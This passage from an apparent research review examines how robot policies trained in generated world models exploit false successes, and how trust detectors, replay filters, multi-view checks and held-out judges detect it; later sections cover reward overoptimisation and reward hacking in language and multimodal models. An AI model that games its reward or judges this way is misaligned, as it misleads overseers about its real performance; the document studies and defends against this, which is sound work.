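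*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) presents MERL, a method that retrains its detector throughout training. In each round, the policy collects six new trajectories in the classical simulator, and MERL uses them to update the world model and a judge that scores progress. MERL then replays stored actions in the world model, compares the results with what really happened, and retrains the detector on the differences. The detector predicts the visual error and the error in the judge's score.

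MERL uses these predictions to choose clips for training and to weight each clip in the policy update. It applies the weights after computing the advantages, so GRPO's normalisation can't cancel them. MERL also measures the world model's average error in each round, and uses less imagined data and shorter rollouts when that error is high.

The results come from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. A policy trained only on simulator experience reached 77.2%.

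| World model | No trust scores | Clip scores only | Clip scores and round-level control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 73.3% | – | 75.1% |
| Updated each round | 76.2% | 77.5% | 79.7% |

Adding imagined data without trust scores made the policy worse than training on simulator experience alone, but adding it with both controls and an updated world model helped. The controls added 1.8 points with a fixed world model and 3.5 with an updated one, so they were still useful after the update. The clip detector alone added only 1.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance without repeated runs.

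A separate experiment tested the clip scores more directly by training policies on equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-trust clips, three times each. Average success during training was 69.9%, 68.3% and 66.7% respectively, and the 95% interval for the difference between high and low trust was 2.0 to 4.4 points. The scores therefore helped identify clips that were more useful for training. They became less reliable deeper into a rollout, where the ranking score (again 0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.80 over the second to fourth chunks to 0.77 over the third and fourth. HaWMPO's 0.94 isn't directly comparable, because it comes from 50 clips with human labels.

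On a physical robot arm, MERL succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, against 24 of 40 for the version without trust scores. This 20-point lead is about two standard errors, which makes it borderline statistically significant. The policies learned from a fixed set of 50 demonstrations per task, so the trial didn't test repeated updates on real hardware, which would need new robot time for every round.

Detectors can also show where new data would help most. Hansen and Wang used signals that require no extra training. One of them, the round-trip signal, decodes the world model's predicted internal state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much the state has changed. A large change suggests that the prediction lies outside what the model can represent. Across 9,000 test sequences, the signals' rank correlations with rollout quality were about 0.80 in absolute value. They used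 the round-trip signal to choose 50 trajectories per task in ten unfamiliar tasks, and retraining on these trajectories raised the planning score from 0.28 to 0.33. Data from expert policies raised it to 0.36.

### Which errors should a detector predict?

A drifting background can raise a clip's visual error without producing a false success, because the grasp may still be correct. Averaging the error over the whole clip can also hide a missing cup, as can averaging the confidence maps of Mei and colleagues. *MEND* (2026), a method that finds and corrects errors in a world model's internal predictions, reports that a small share of the prediction contains a disproportionate share of the error.

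MERL offers some evidence for basing trust scores on both visual error and the judge's error. Its average success over training was 70.6% with the combined score, compared with 67.0% using visual error alone, 66.6% using the judge's error alone, and 66.1% using random scores.

Kong and colleagues train their detector on overrated rewards instead of visual errors. Its inputs include the reward model's scores and uncertainty, and its training labels come from executing the same actions in LIBERO. Of the 310 sequences the reward model preferred, 23 were badly overrated, and the detector distinguished these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.77. In the fifth it rated riskiest, 14 of 62 sequences were badly overrated, compared with 1 of 62 in the fifth it rated safest. Rejecting the entire riskiest fifth would discard a lot of usable data, because the other 48 sequences were not badly overrated.

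Kong and colleagues also compared this target with two others: the size of the reward error, and whether a sequence was worse than the one it would replace. Policies reached 76.25% with the original target and 75.60% and 75.85% with the alternatives. With three training runs per target, these differences are too small to show which target is best.

*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in filtering generated training videos. It generates a robot video, then uses another network to infer the actions, which can be wrong even when the video is realistic. To catch these errors, it replays the actions in a classical simulator, and a trained network checks whether the robot moves the same way in the replay and the generated video. The checking network learns from real recordings paired with correct or deliberately mismatched replays, so nobody has to label examples.

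In 400 videos that Kim and colleagues checked by hand, 27 had accurate footage but wrong actions. Their filter rejected 19 of these, while a vision-language model that rated physical plausibility rejected one. Policies trained on the unfiltered videos succeeded in 22.7% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks. Two plausibility filters raised this to 22.8% and 23.0%, while the complete method, which combines a plausibility check with the replay, raised it to 29.3%. With 1,200 test episodes per policy, chance variation in testing is very unlikely to explain the complete method's gain.

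Plausibility checks remove some bad footage. In *FailureGen* (2026), which generates videos of robot failures, filtering with human review removed 9.8% of the clips in one dataset and 11.2% in another. But a reviewer who sees only the video can't tell that a clean, believable grasp would have failed.

Kim and colleagues' replay wouldn't catch that error either, because it checks the robot's movement and not what happens to the object. The world models in Duan and colleagues' tests placed objects less accurately than the robot's arm.

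## Does generating the same success again, or from another viewpoint, expose a false one?

A video world model starts each clip from random noise, so if a cup ends up in the gripper only by chance, a second video of the same actions will probably show the cup on the table. Wang and colleagues use this idea for a filter in RAW-Dream, their method for training robot policies on tasks that the world model has never seen. The filter doesn't need a second world model or a trained detector.

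### Replaying the actions with fresh noise

Wang and colleagues trained their world model on data from the same robot as in their tests, but from different tasks. They began with LIBERO-90, a collection of 90 simulated tasks with about 4,500 demonstrations. They trained a policy on the demonstrations, added random noise to its actions, and recorded its successes and failures across all 90 tasks to train the world model. They then gave the policy one demonstration of each task in the four test suites and had it practise in the generated world. This is a demanding test because a world model is more likely to generate false successes in unfamiliar scenes.

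The filter, called dual-noise verification, works on one GRPO group of eight imagined rollouts at a time.

1. The judge, Qwen3-VL, watches each rollout and returns "success" or "failure".
2. For every success, the world model replays the same actions from the same first frame, with new random noise for each chunk of eight frames.
3. The judge watches the new video. If the verdict is "success" again, the rollout keeps its reward.
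4. If the second verdict is "failure", the program flags the rollout and replaces its reward with the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no influence on the policy.
5. If the program flags more than two rollouts in a group, it drops the whole group.

Suppose the judge passes three of the eight rollouts and one of the three fails its replay. The remaining two successes and five failures have a mean reward of 0.29. The flagged rollout is assigned that mean as its reward, so its advantage is zero. The two confirmed successes each have an advantage of +1.69, and the failures each have −0.68. Without the filter, each of the three passed rollouts would have had an advantage of +1.29.

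Ignoring a flagged rollout is more cautious than counting it as a failure. A failed replay doesn't prove that the first video was wrong, because the error could be in the second one. If the filter flags a real success by mistake, training loses one good example but doesn't push the policy away from it. But the policy doesn't learn to avoid the false successes that the filter catches. The filter also never replays failures, so it can't recover real successes that the world model or the judge missed.

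Wang and colleagues compare verdicts instead of pixels because low-level video measures often have little to do with the task. Comparing verdicts also needs no threshold for how different two videos may be. But a verdict records only a video's outcome. If the cup jumps into the gripper in one video and slides into it in the other, the judge may pass both, and the filter counts them as agreeing.

### Did the policies improve?

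Wang and colleagues tested the filter with two world models. One had no training data from the test suites, and the other had also trained on the ten demonstrations per suite that the policy received. The table gives real success rates in LIBERO as percentages.

| World model | Filter | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | no | 64.0 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 30.8 | 49.4 |
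| Unadapted | yes | 65.8 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 35.8 | 52.3 |
| Lightly adapted | no | 72.4 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 30.8 | 54.5 |
| Lightly adapted | yes | 73.2 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 36.6 | 57.1 |

With 500 test episodes per suite, the difference between two policies on one suite has a standard error of about three points, so even the gains on Long, of 5.0 and 5.8 points, are borderline on their own. Taken together, though, the eight comparisons suggest that the filter probably helps by a few points. All eight favour it, and each comes from a separate pair of training runs. The average gain is 2.75 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, estimated from the spread of the eight gains. This estimate reflects luck in both training and testing, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because they share test suites and starting policies.

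Long tasks are also where we would expect a second video to help most. The recordings that Wang and colleagues used to test their world models average 472 frames, or 59 chunks, on Long, compared with about 20 chunks on Spatial. Every chunk is another chance for the two videos to diverge. Jiang and colleagues limit the build-up of errors by starting some rollouts from recorded frames near the decisive contact. In their example, a rollout from the beginning ended in a false success, while the shorter one correctly showed the failure.

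The results from early in training are less clear. Wang and colleagues say that the filter speeds up early learning, but with the unadapted world model, average success after 10 updates was about 45% with the filter and 46% without it. On Long, both versions were at 26.8% after 20 updates and differed only later. On Object, where the generated video was worst, real success without the filter fell from 53.2% after 10 updates to 46.0% after 20, a larger drop than chance variation in testing would usually produce. With the filter, it fell from 49.0% to 47.2%. The filter may have reduced the decline, but after 20 updates the two policies were almost equally good.

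The replays made video generation take about 1.3 times as long. Since only passed rollouts need a replay, this suggests that around 30% of rollouts passed. The multiple would rise as the policy improved, to about 1.8 for a policy that passes 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the rewards was false before and after filtering. They show three examples in which the first video ends in success and the second in failure, but not what the same actions do in the LIBERO simulator. Replaying the kept and flagged rollouts there would show how many false successes the filter catches and how many real ones it discards. In their trial on a physical arm, average success on four tasks rose from 50.0% to 71.7% after training in a world model that had learned from about four hours of unstructured play with the robot. They didn't train a policy without the filter for comparison,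 so the trial doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

### False successes that repeat

How much the filter can achieve depends on how often false and true successes pass the replay. Let *w* be the share of rewarded rollouts that are false, *a* the chance that a false success passes again, and *b* the chance that a true one does. After the replay,

false share of rewards = *wa* ÷ (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

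In the earlier example of a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, 31 of every 100 rewarded rollouts are false successes. If 30% of the false successes and 90% of the true ones repeat, about 9 false and 62 true successes remain, so the false share falls to 13%. If 90% of both repeat, about 28 false and 62 true successes remain. The false share is still 31%, and the replay has only used computing time and discarded ten rollouts.

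A second replay would cut the false share from 13% to about 5% if every false success had a 30% chance of repeating each time. But an average of 30% could also mean that three in ten false successes always repeat and the others never do. A second replay would then remove only true successes, and the false share would rise slightly, to 14%.

Training can make repeatable errors more common. Suppose one failing movement looks like a success in 30% of generated videos and another does so in 95%. Without the filter, the second earns a reward about three times as often as the first. With the filter, both videos must show a success, which happens 9% of the time for the first movement and 90% for the second, so the ratio grows to ten to one. A policy that discovers both movements will shift toward the second, which the filter rarely catches.

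Wang and colleagues found a repeatable error, which they call first-frame ghosting, in their own world model. The first frame is the only real image in an imagined rollout, so the model receives it as a reference at every step, along with recent generated frames. In unfamiliar scenes, the model relied on this reference too much and copied the original layout into later frames, so an object that the arm had moved would reappear where it started. Both videos in a replay use the same first frame, so both are likely to contain the ghost. This can make a real success look like a failure, but it could also restore an object that the arm had knocked away and allow a grasp that should be impossible.

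The remedy was to change the generator so that, after the first few chunks, it adds slightly more noise to the reference frame with each new chunk, up to a limit. This makes the model depend more on recent frames. The ghosts disappear in the example videos, but Wang and colleagues don't measure how the change affects the rewards.

Replaying also fails to catch mistakes that the judge makes consistently. On Goal, where Qwen3-VL was least precise, the filter added 3.4 points with one world model and 0.2 with the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter offers little help when the judge is unreliable.

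### Adding a second camera

Generating the video again with fresh noise doesn't change the camera's viewpoint. A side view could have corrected the judge that classified a toy above a towel as being on it. Many robots have several cameras, often including one on the wrist, and some world models generate video for all of them.

An extra camera view is most reliable when the footage is correct. *MVR* (2026) calculates rewards from several views in classical simulators, where every view shows the same true state. Adding a wrist camera made little difference to average success over ten tasks (51% with it and 54% without, well within the reported spread), but it clearly helped on some tasks that depend on contact, such as unplugging a peg.

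In a generated world, the second view is also a prediction. *ViewDreamer* (Mao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a video generator on robot footage and had it generate each view separately. In one clip, the head camera shows a yellow block still on the table, while the chest and wrist cameras show it in the gripper. At least one view must be wrong, so the disagreement is a useful warning.

Their own model generates the views together. After each block of the network, a small module collects information from all views in four shared vectors and feeds it back to every view. Consistency among three views was 75.7 out of 100 with joint generation and 69.3 with separate generation.

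Both approaches are weak at catching false successes because separately generated views often disagree even when the attempt really succeeded. Wrist cameras, which are closest to the grasp, are the main difficulty because they move quickly. Nearly every model that Mao and colleagues tested was worst at wrist views. In *Mem-World* (2026), pixel accuracy was 25.3 decibels for an outside camera and 19.2 for the wrist camera, so the wrist view had about four times the squared error.

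Jointly generated views have the opposite problem of agreeing even when the success is false. If the shared vectors represent a cup in the gripper, every camera will show it, even if the actions would not have put it there. The views' agreement doesn't confirm the prediction, because they all depend on it.

The formula for replays also applies to a second view. If a separately generated view confirms 30% of the 31 false successes and 60% of the 69 true ones, the false share falls from 31% to 18%, but about half of the rewarded rollouts are lost. If a jointly generated view confirms 95% of the false successes and 98% of the true ones, the false share is still 30%.

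Joint generation may still prevent some errors. *Ctrl-World* (2025) reports that predicting outside and wrist views together substantially reduced hallucinations. *ProWorld*, which also learned from failed attempts, can generate a missed banana pickup and an unfinished cloth fold from three viewpoints. But a developer can't tell from these improvements to the world model which of the remaining successes are false.

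Views can also agree in appearance without showing a consistent 3D scene. *PAIWorld* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to improve consistency. One let the views exchange information during generation, and the other trained the model to match features from a network that captures 3D structure. On a measure of 3D disagreement, where lower is better, the original model scored 16.84. Exchanging information lowered this to 15.91, the 3D training target alone to 16.12, and both together to 14.20. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain from exchange alone to shortcuts such as copying textures from one view to another.

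### Measuring agreement in 3D

This disagreement measure, MEt3R, estimates the 3D position of the points in two images and projects the image features into one camera's view. It then calculates how much the features differ where the two images overlap. Mao and colleagues build their consistency score on it by comparing each generated pair of views with the real pair. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

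100 × √(min(1, *d*ᵣ ÷ *d*ₘ) × min(1, *o*ₘ ÷ *o*ᵣ))

where *d* is the difference between the features, *o* is the share of the image that overlaps, and the subscripts stand for real (r) and model-generated (m) views. If the generated views overlap as much as the real ones but differ twice as much, the score is 71.

This measure works for comparing world models, but it would be a poor check on rewards. It requires real footage of the same events, which doesn't exist for an imagined rollout. It also takes the median over eight moments in the clip, so the score would hardly change if a block were in the gripper in one view and on the table in another for two or three of those moments. Even at those moments, a small block has little effect because the measure covers the whole overlapping area.

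A nearly motionless video can also score well. The model Genie-Envisioner, which produced one in one of the examples, scored 71.8, higher than the fine-tuned model's separately generated views.

Mao and colleagues also asked a vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon, whether all the views showed the same object positions, gripper state and stage of the task. This test needs no real footage and is closer to what a reward check would need. On a scale of 1 to 5, separate views averaged 2.22 and joint views 2.47. But real videos averaged only 3.42, so a strict threshold would reject many true successes.

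Three other measures work on a single video from a moving camera. *VideoGPA* (2026) estimates the depth and camera position for each frame, reconstructs the scene, renders it again from the same positions and compares the result with the original frames. A large difference suggests that no single 3D scene could have produced the video. *VIGOR* (2026) compares individual points instead of whole images, and *VGGRPO* (2026) averages the error over only the three worst views, so that low errors in the other views don't mask a local failure. *IC-World* (2025) uses two generated videos of one scene and measures the distance between the 3D points reconstructed from each. All four use their scores to improve the video generator, and VIGOR can also use its score to choose among candidate videos during generation.

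These measures suit tours of a static scene better than robot tasks. Moving objects cause large reprojection errors even in a correct video, so *WorldAlign* (2026) excludes those objects and scores only the static background. But success in a robot task usually depends on the object that moves.

Optimising for consistency can lead to reward hacking too. The WorldAlign score improves if the camera barely moves, so the method penalises videos with too little camera motion. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) tracks points forward and backward through a video and checks whether they return to where they started. It also found that nearly static videos score well, and it discourages them by comparing each video with one from the original generator. An agent rewarded for consistency might find similar shortcuts, such as holding an object where only one camera can see it.

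A consistent 3D scene can also show the wrong outcome. Huang and colleagues list ten WorldArena leaderboard entries, all of which score above 91 out of 100 for 3D accuracy but between 58 and 74 for physics. The four entries with the best 3D accuracy also have the best physics scores, which suggests that 3D accuracy carries some information about physics. But these four are among the five with the lowest motion quality scores, so their videos may be easier to keep consistent because less happens in them. The scores also compare different models, whereas a reward check must separate true from false successes within one model.

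Good image quality is also an unreliable sign of success. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) tested a model that predicts both future images and a robot's actions. As the researchers moved the camera further around the scene, the robot's success rate fell from 53% to 3%, while the quality of the predicted images hardly changed.

No published study appears to have tested whether disagreement between generated views, or a high reprojection error, identifies false successes during an agent's training. The closest work is by Chen and colleagues, who lower rewards using a detector trained partly on depth errors. *World-Env* feeds 3D features into its world model to make the video more consistent, but its reward still comes from one judge that doesn't compare views.

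### Rendering every view from one scene

Some world models predict a 3D scene directly. *SplatWAM* (2026) represents the scene as a set of 3D Gaussians, soft coloured blobs that a program can render from any angle, and predicts how they change after each action. Images rendered from the same predicted scene agree automatically, so their agreement is no evidence that the predicted motion is right.

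Extra views of this kind could still correct the judge. If the predicted scene has a toy floating above a towel, a side view would show the gap that the front camera hides. But if the scene has fruit in a gripper that should be empty, every view will show the fruit. SplatWAM lists reinforcement learning in imagined 3D rollouts as future work, so neither case has been tested.

A reconstructed scene provides an independent check if something other than the world model determines how the objects move. *Robot-GST* (2026) reconstructs the real workspace and runs candidate actions in a physics simulator, with separate models for rigid and soft objects. The robot executes the actions only if they are physically feasible, avoid collisions and leave the objects in the required final state. Such a simulator could show the gripper closing on nothing if the reconstructed shapes and contact physics are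 accurate enough. Robot-GST uses its simulator to approve actions for a real robot, not to correct training rewards.

### Comparing an attempt with an expert's

A second generated video can also show what a successful attempt should look like. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, use no success judge. They start from a recorded frame, let the policy choose a sequence of actions, and reward it for producing video similar to that of an expert demonstration:

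reward = −Σ (λ₁ × pixel difference + λ₂ × perceptual difference)

The sum runs over all frames, the perceptual difference comes from a network that compares image features, and the two λs set the weights.

Li and colleagues tried three references. The simplest version compared the policy's actions directly with the expert's, without using the world model, and raised average success on LIBERO by 1.1 points from 86.6%. Comparing generated video with the real recording of the expert brought a moderate improvement. In the best version, they ran the expert's actions through the same world model and compared the two generated videos, which raised success to 91.1% after 400 updates. If they used the usual 500 test episodes per suite, the 4.5-point gain is clearly larger than chance variation in testing would produce, but the 1.1-point gain is not.

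Comparing the policy's generated video with the expert's is fairer when the same world model generates both. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which already cancels any visual error that affects all rollouts equally. But some errors depend on the actions. If the world model blurs the gripper whenever it touches an object, a rollout that touches nothing could match sharp, real footage of the expert better than one that grasps correctly. If the world model also generates the expert's video, that video has the same blur, so the correct grasp matches it.

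This reward should discourage some false successes. If an odd twist of the wrist makes a cup appear in the gripper, the attempt still scores badly because the arm looks wrong in most frames. A near miss is harder to catch because the arm follows almost the same path as the expert's. If the world model wrongly shows the cup rising, the two videos match and the policy receives nearly the full reward. Even if the world model correctly leaves the cup on the table, the cup may fill only 2% of the image, so the failure lowers the reward only slightly. Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with a success judge or count false successes.

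The protection also depends on having a good demonstration for each starting point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the expert data limits what the policy can learn. If the policy finds a faster or safer way to do the task, its video will look less like the expert's, so its reward will be lower.

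## What does a judge kept out of training add?

The defences described so far all change the reward, and the policy may learn to exploit the changed reward too. A held-out judge never contributes to the reward. It periodically scores a sample of the policy's rollouts during training, and the developer compares its scores with those of the training judge, which supplies the reward. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls, the developer can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy.

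According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Training makes the policy do more of whatever the training judge passes, including what it passes by mistake, so the judge becomes less accurate on the rollouts it has to score. Training doesn't push the policy toward the held-out judge's mistakes, except where both judges make the same ones.

### The score that peaks and falls

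Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

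The gold score depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities have changed. If the gold score starts at zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-*n* sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher.

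The reinforcement-learning formula also works with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it for methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes rising reward with declining evaluations as the recurring pattern in such training runs.

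A developer can decide when to stop by measuring the peak with a held-out judge. The formulas can't be used to predict the peak in advance, because α and β differ between reward models and estimating them requires gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

A fall in the held-out judge's score while the training judge's score rises is also stronger evidence of exploitation than a slower rise. Suppose the training judge's score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any apparent gain is then noise, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise can't explain the decline, which they attribute mainly to the policy reaching responses unlike those the reward model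 learned from.

### Watching a training run

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a held-out judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company) both scored answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

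In the medical run with the largest model, the held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper in the science run, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600, so going back to its best checkpoint would have recovered more than 20 points.

Yang and colleagues check whether the two judges' scores diverge, whatever the size of the gap between them. A judge that is always 10 points too strict gives lower scores throughout, but this can't make its scores fall while the other judge's rise. A held-out judge whose errors change with the policy could still produce a false alarm, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

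The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token. Using it to score one rollout for every 20 that the training judge scores would roughly double the total cost of judging. Using it for every reward would multiply the cost by 20 and leave the developer without an independent check.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence in models that answer questions about images. In one task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but the reward favoured refusal. The reward of a 2-billion-parameter model rose, but a much larger model used only for evaluation rated its answers 0.98 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 than before reinforcement learning. The larger model classified 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking. In a chart-reading task where the reward checked only the format, the reward grew 4.7-fold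 while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

Their most useful measure for generated worlds is the newly rewarded failure rate. Among the cases where the trained model earns more reward than the starting model did, it is the share that the held-out judge classifies as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all answers, the gains in reward are concentrated in bad answers. A robotics team could run the old and new policies from the same starting positions, select the rollouts that only the new policy passes, and use the held-out judge to check how many of those actually succeeded.

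An average score can also rise while some results get worse. With a better reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's average rating rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than before. A robot policy could likewise improve on nine tasks while learning an exploit on the tenth, so the held-out scores should be recorded for each task.

Yao and colleagues note that their judge comes from the same model family as the policy and that they did no large-scale human labelling. In part of the chart-reading work, the judge also supplied some of the reward. Adding its check on visual evidence to the reward lowered the measured hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%, but the judge was then no longer held out, so the policy may just have learned to satisfy it.

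### How much does the choice of judge matter?

Wang and colleagues compared three training judges in the same generated worlds, without their replay filter. As the reference, they used LIBERO's own success signal, which was never part of the reward.

- **Qwen3-VL** is a general vision-language model and had no training on the target tasks.
- **The small classifier** learned from ten successful demonstrations per suite. Clips from the end of a demonstration counted as successes, and clips from earlier in it or from other tasks counted as failures.
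- **Robometer** is a specialised reward model trained on about a million robot trajectories, including LIBERO data from the test suites.

The table gives real success rates as percentages after training in the world model that had no data from the test suites.

| Judge | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 20.2 | 43.4 |
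| Qwen3-VL | 64.0 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 30.8 | 49.4 |
| Small classifier | 50.6 | 23.2 | 37.2 | 15.6 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 68.4 | 50.0 | 61.8 | 22.0 | 50.6 |

Training with the small classifier made the policy worse on every suite and halved its success on Object. The classifier's training data included no failed attempts at the right task, and Wang and colleagues report that it overfitted to the look of expert demonstrations. Its original pass threshold of 0.9 rejected nearly every rollout, so they lowered it to 0.5. In a world model that had also been trained on the ten demonstrations, training with the classifier still reduced average success to 40.0%. A developer who relied only on the classifier's judgments could easily have mistaken this decline for progress.

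Robometer's 1.2-point lead over Qwen3-VL could be due to chance. But on Long, Robometer did about nine points worse than Qwen3-VL with both world models, which chance in testing is unlikely to explain. Qwen3-VL and the small classifier differed by 17.7 points, about six times the effect of the replay filter in the same world model, so a developer should probably test the judge before adding a filter.

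The obvious test is to run each judge on real rollouts with known outcomes. Wang and colleagues ran Robometer on the same LIBERO trajectories as Qwen3-VL. These are the results for the suites where the judges did well and badly:

| Suite | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

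On Goal, nearly three quarters of the rollouts that Robometer passed were failures. If half the rollouts were successes, it passed about 23% of the failures and 9% of the successes, which is worse than guessing. Training with it still raised real success on Goal, by 9.6 points with one world model and by 1.0 with the other.

One possible explanation is that the table pools ten tasks, whereas GRPO compares rollouts of the same task. Suppose the policy always fails one task, but a judge passes every attempt. These false passes badly lower the judge's pooled precision, but training discards that task's rollout groups because all the verdicts are the same. Precision and recall for each task would better predict how a judge will perform in training.

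A judge that does well on such a test can still fail in training. On Object, Qwen3-VL was accurate on real footage, but the world model's poor video kept the policy from improving.

### Correcting a judge before training

In the nut-assembly run in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the agent earned rewards without ever succeeding. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, often labeled attempts successful too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. The researchers could see the problem because the simulator tracked true success separately from the reward.

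Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. It takes a few successful demonstrations, usually three, and cuts each into every possible opening section, so a demonstration with 100 steps gives 100 clips. Most of these end before the task is complete. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it improves

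score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips passed

Because the weight is small, a false success lowers the score far more than a missed one. In a task where the robot picks up a can and puts it in its place, the judge at first passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all of the finished ones. With the new instruction, it passed none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, and the score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. A judge that rejects everything would score 1.000, almost as high. Some searches get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, so the method runs ten searches and takes the best result.

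The new instructions define success in detail, for example by requiring that a mug be fully under the coffee machine. More detail doesn't always help, though. Wang and colleagues found that robot-specific criteria made their judge too strict, and that a short, general prompt worked better.

Training with the corrected judge improved policies' success rates by up to 40% on simulated tasks. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the corrected judge led to a success rate about 20% higher than the original judge after roughly 100 episodes, and matched rewards from a manually defined success check. None of these policies trained in a generated world, but their results are stronger evidence than the false-positive rate of zero, because the program measured that rate on the same clips it had used to choose the instruction. Those clips also came only from successful demonstrations, so they contained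 no failed grasps or misplaced objects.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. Its judge, which scored the output of software agents, agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the remaining 39 was about 41%. A held-out judge therefore needs a final test on labelled examples that nobody used to write or select its prompt.

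### Mistakes that both judges make

A held-out judge doesn't reveal the training judge's mistakes if it makes the same ones. Suppose a policy's real success rate stays at 40% while the share of rollouts that the training judge wrongly marks as successful grows from 5% to 25%. The training judge's score rises from 45% to 65%. A perfect held-out judge's score would stay at 40%, but the score from one that makes four fifths of the same mistakes would rise from 44% to 60%, and the policy would appear to be improving.

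Using judges from different model families, as Yang and colleagues did, should reduce this overlap. Robometer and Qwen3-VL would be a weaker pair because Robometer is built on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Both were unreliable on Goal. Judges from different families still share some errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ensembles.

Like an ensemble, a held-out judge that sees only generated footage can't detect errors in footage that looks clean and plausible. In the example above, if wrong footage caused all the false successes, the success rate under even a perfect held-out judge would rise from 45% to 65%, the same as under the training judge.

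To detect errors in the generated footage, the developer has to run the policy on a robot or in a classical simulator and have the held-out judge score that footage too. If the judge passes 65% of the generated rollouts but only 40% of the real ones from similar starting positions, the world model is probably too optimistic. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of footage. Comparing its verdicts with a few human labels on the real footage would check its accuracy there, but not on the generated footage. Training the judge on real outcomes should also help, and *VLAW* fine-tunes its reward model on real-robot rollouts for this purpose. However, *VLAW* then uses that reward model to supply rewards, so another judge would have to do the monitoring.

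### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimisation

Once a developer uses the held-out judge to choose a checkpoint, the judge's score for that checkpoint is no longer a fair estimate, partly because of luck. Suppose a run saves 30 checkpoints that are all equally good, with a pass rate of 60%, and the judge scores 100 independent rollouts from each. The standard error is 4.9 points, and the best-scoring checkpoint will on average appear to pass 70%. With 500 rollouts each, its score will still be 4.5 points too high on average. Later checkpoints will then seem worse than the chosen one even if nothing has changed. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new rollouts removes the bias due to luck.

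New rollouts don't remove the judge's systematic errors. Its bias will raise the scores of some checkpoints more than those of others, and choosing the highest score favours those checkpoints. If real success and the judge's bias vary equally across checkpoints, independently and with normal distributions, only half of a checkpoint's apparent lead is real on average. A lead of eight points would then mean about four points of real improvement.

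The pressure from this kind of selection grows slowly. For best-of-*n* sampling, Gao and colleagues use the formula

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which gives 2.4 for a choice among 30 candidates and 4.7 for a choice among 300. Checkpoints aren't independent samples from one policy, so these figures are only a rough guide. But 300 candidates is a realistic number if a team tries ten penalty weights and saves 30 checkpoints with each. The same held-out judge may then guide the next project as well, and the team's methods gradually adapt to it without any single run using it as a reward.

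A simple precaution is to use one judge to choose the checkpoint and keep another for a single final test. Teams can also replace the held-out judge after a certain number of decisions. The new judge's scores won't be directly comparable with the old judge's, so both should score a few of the same checkpoints before the change.

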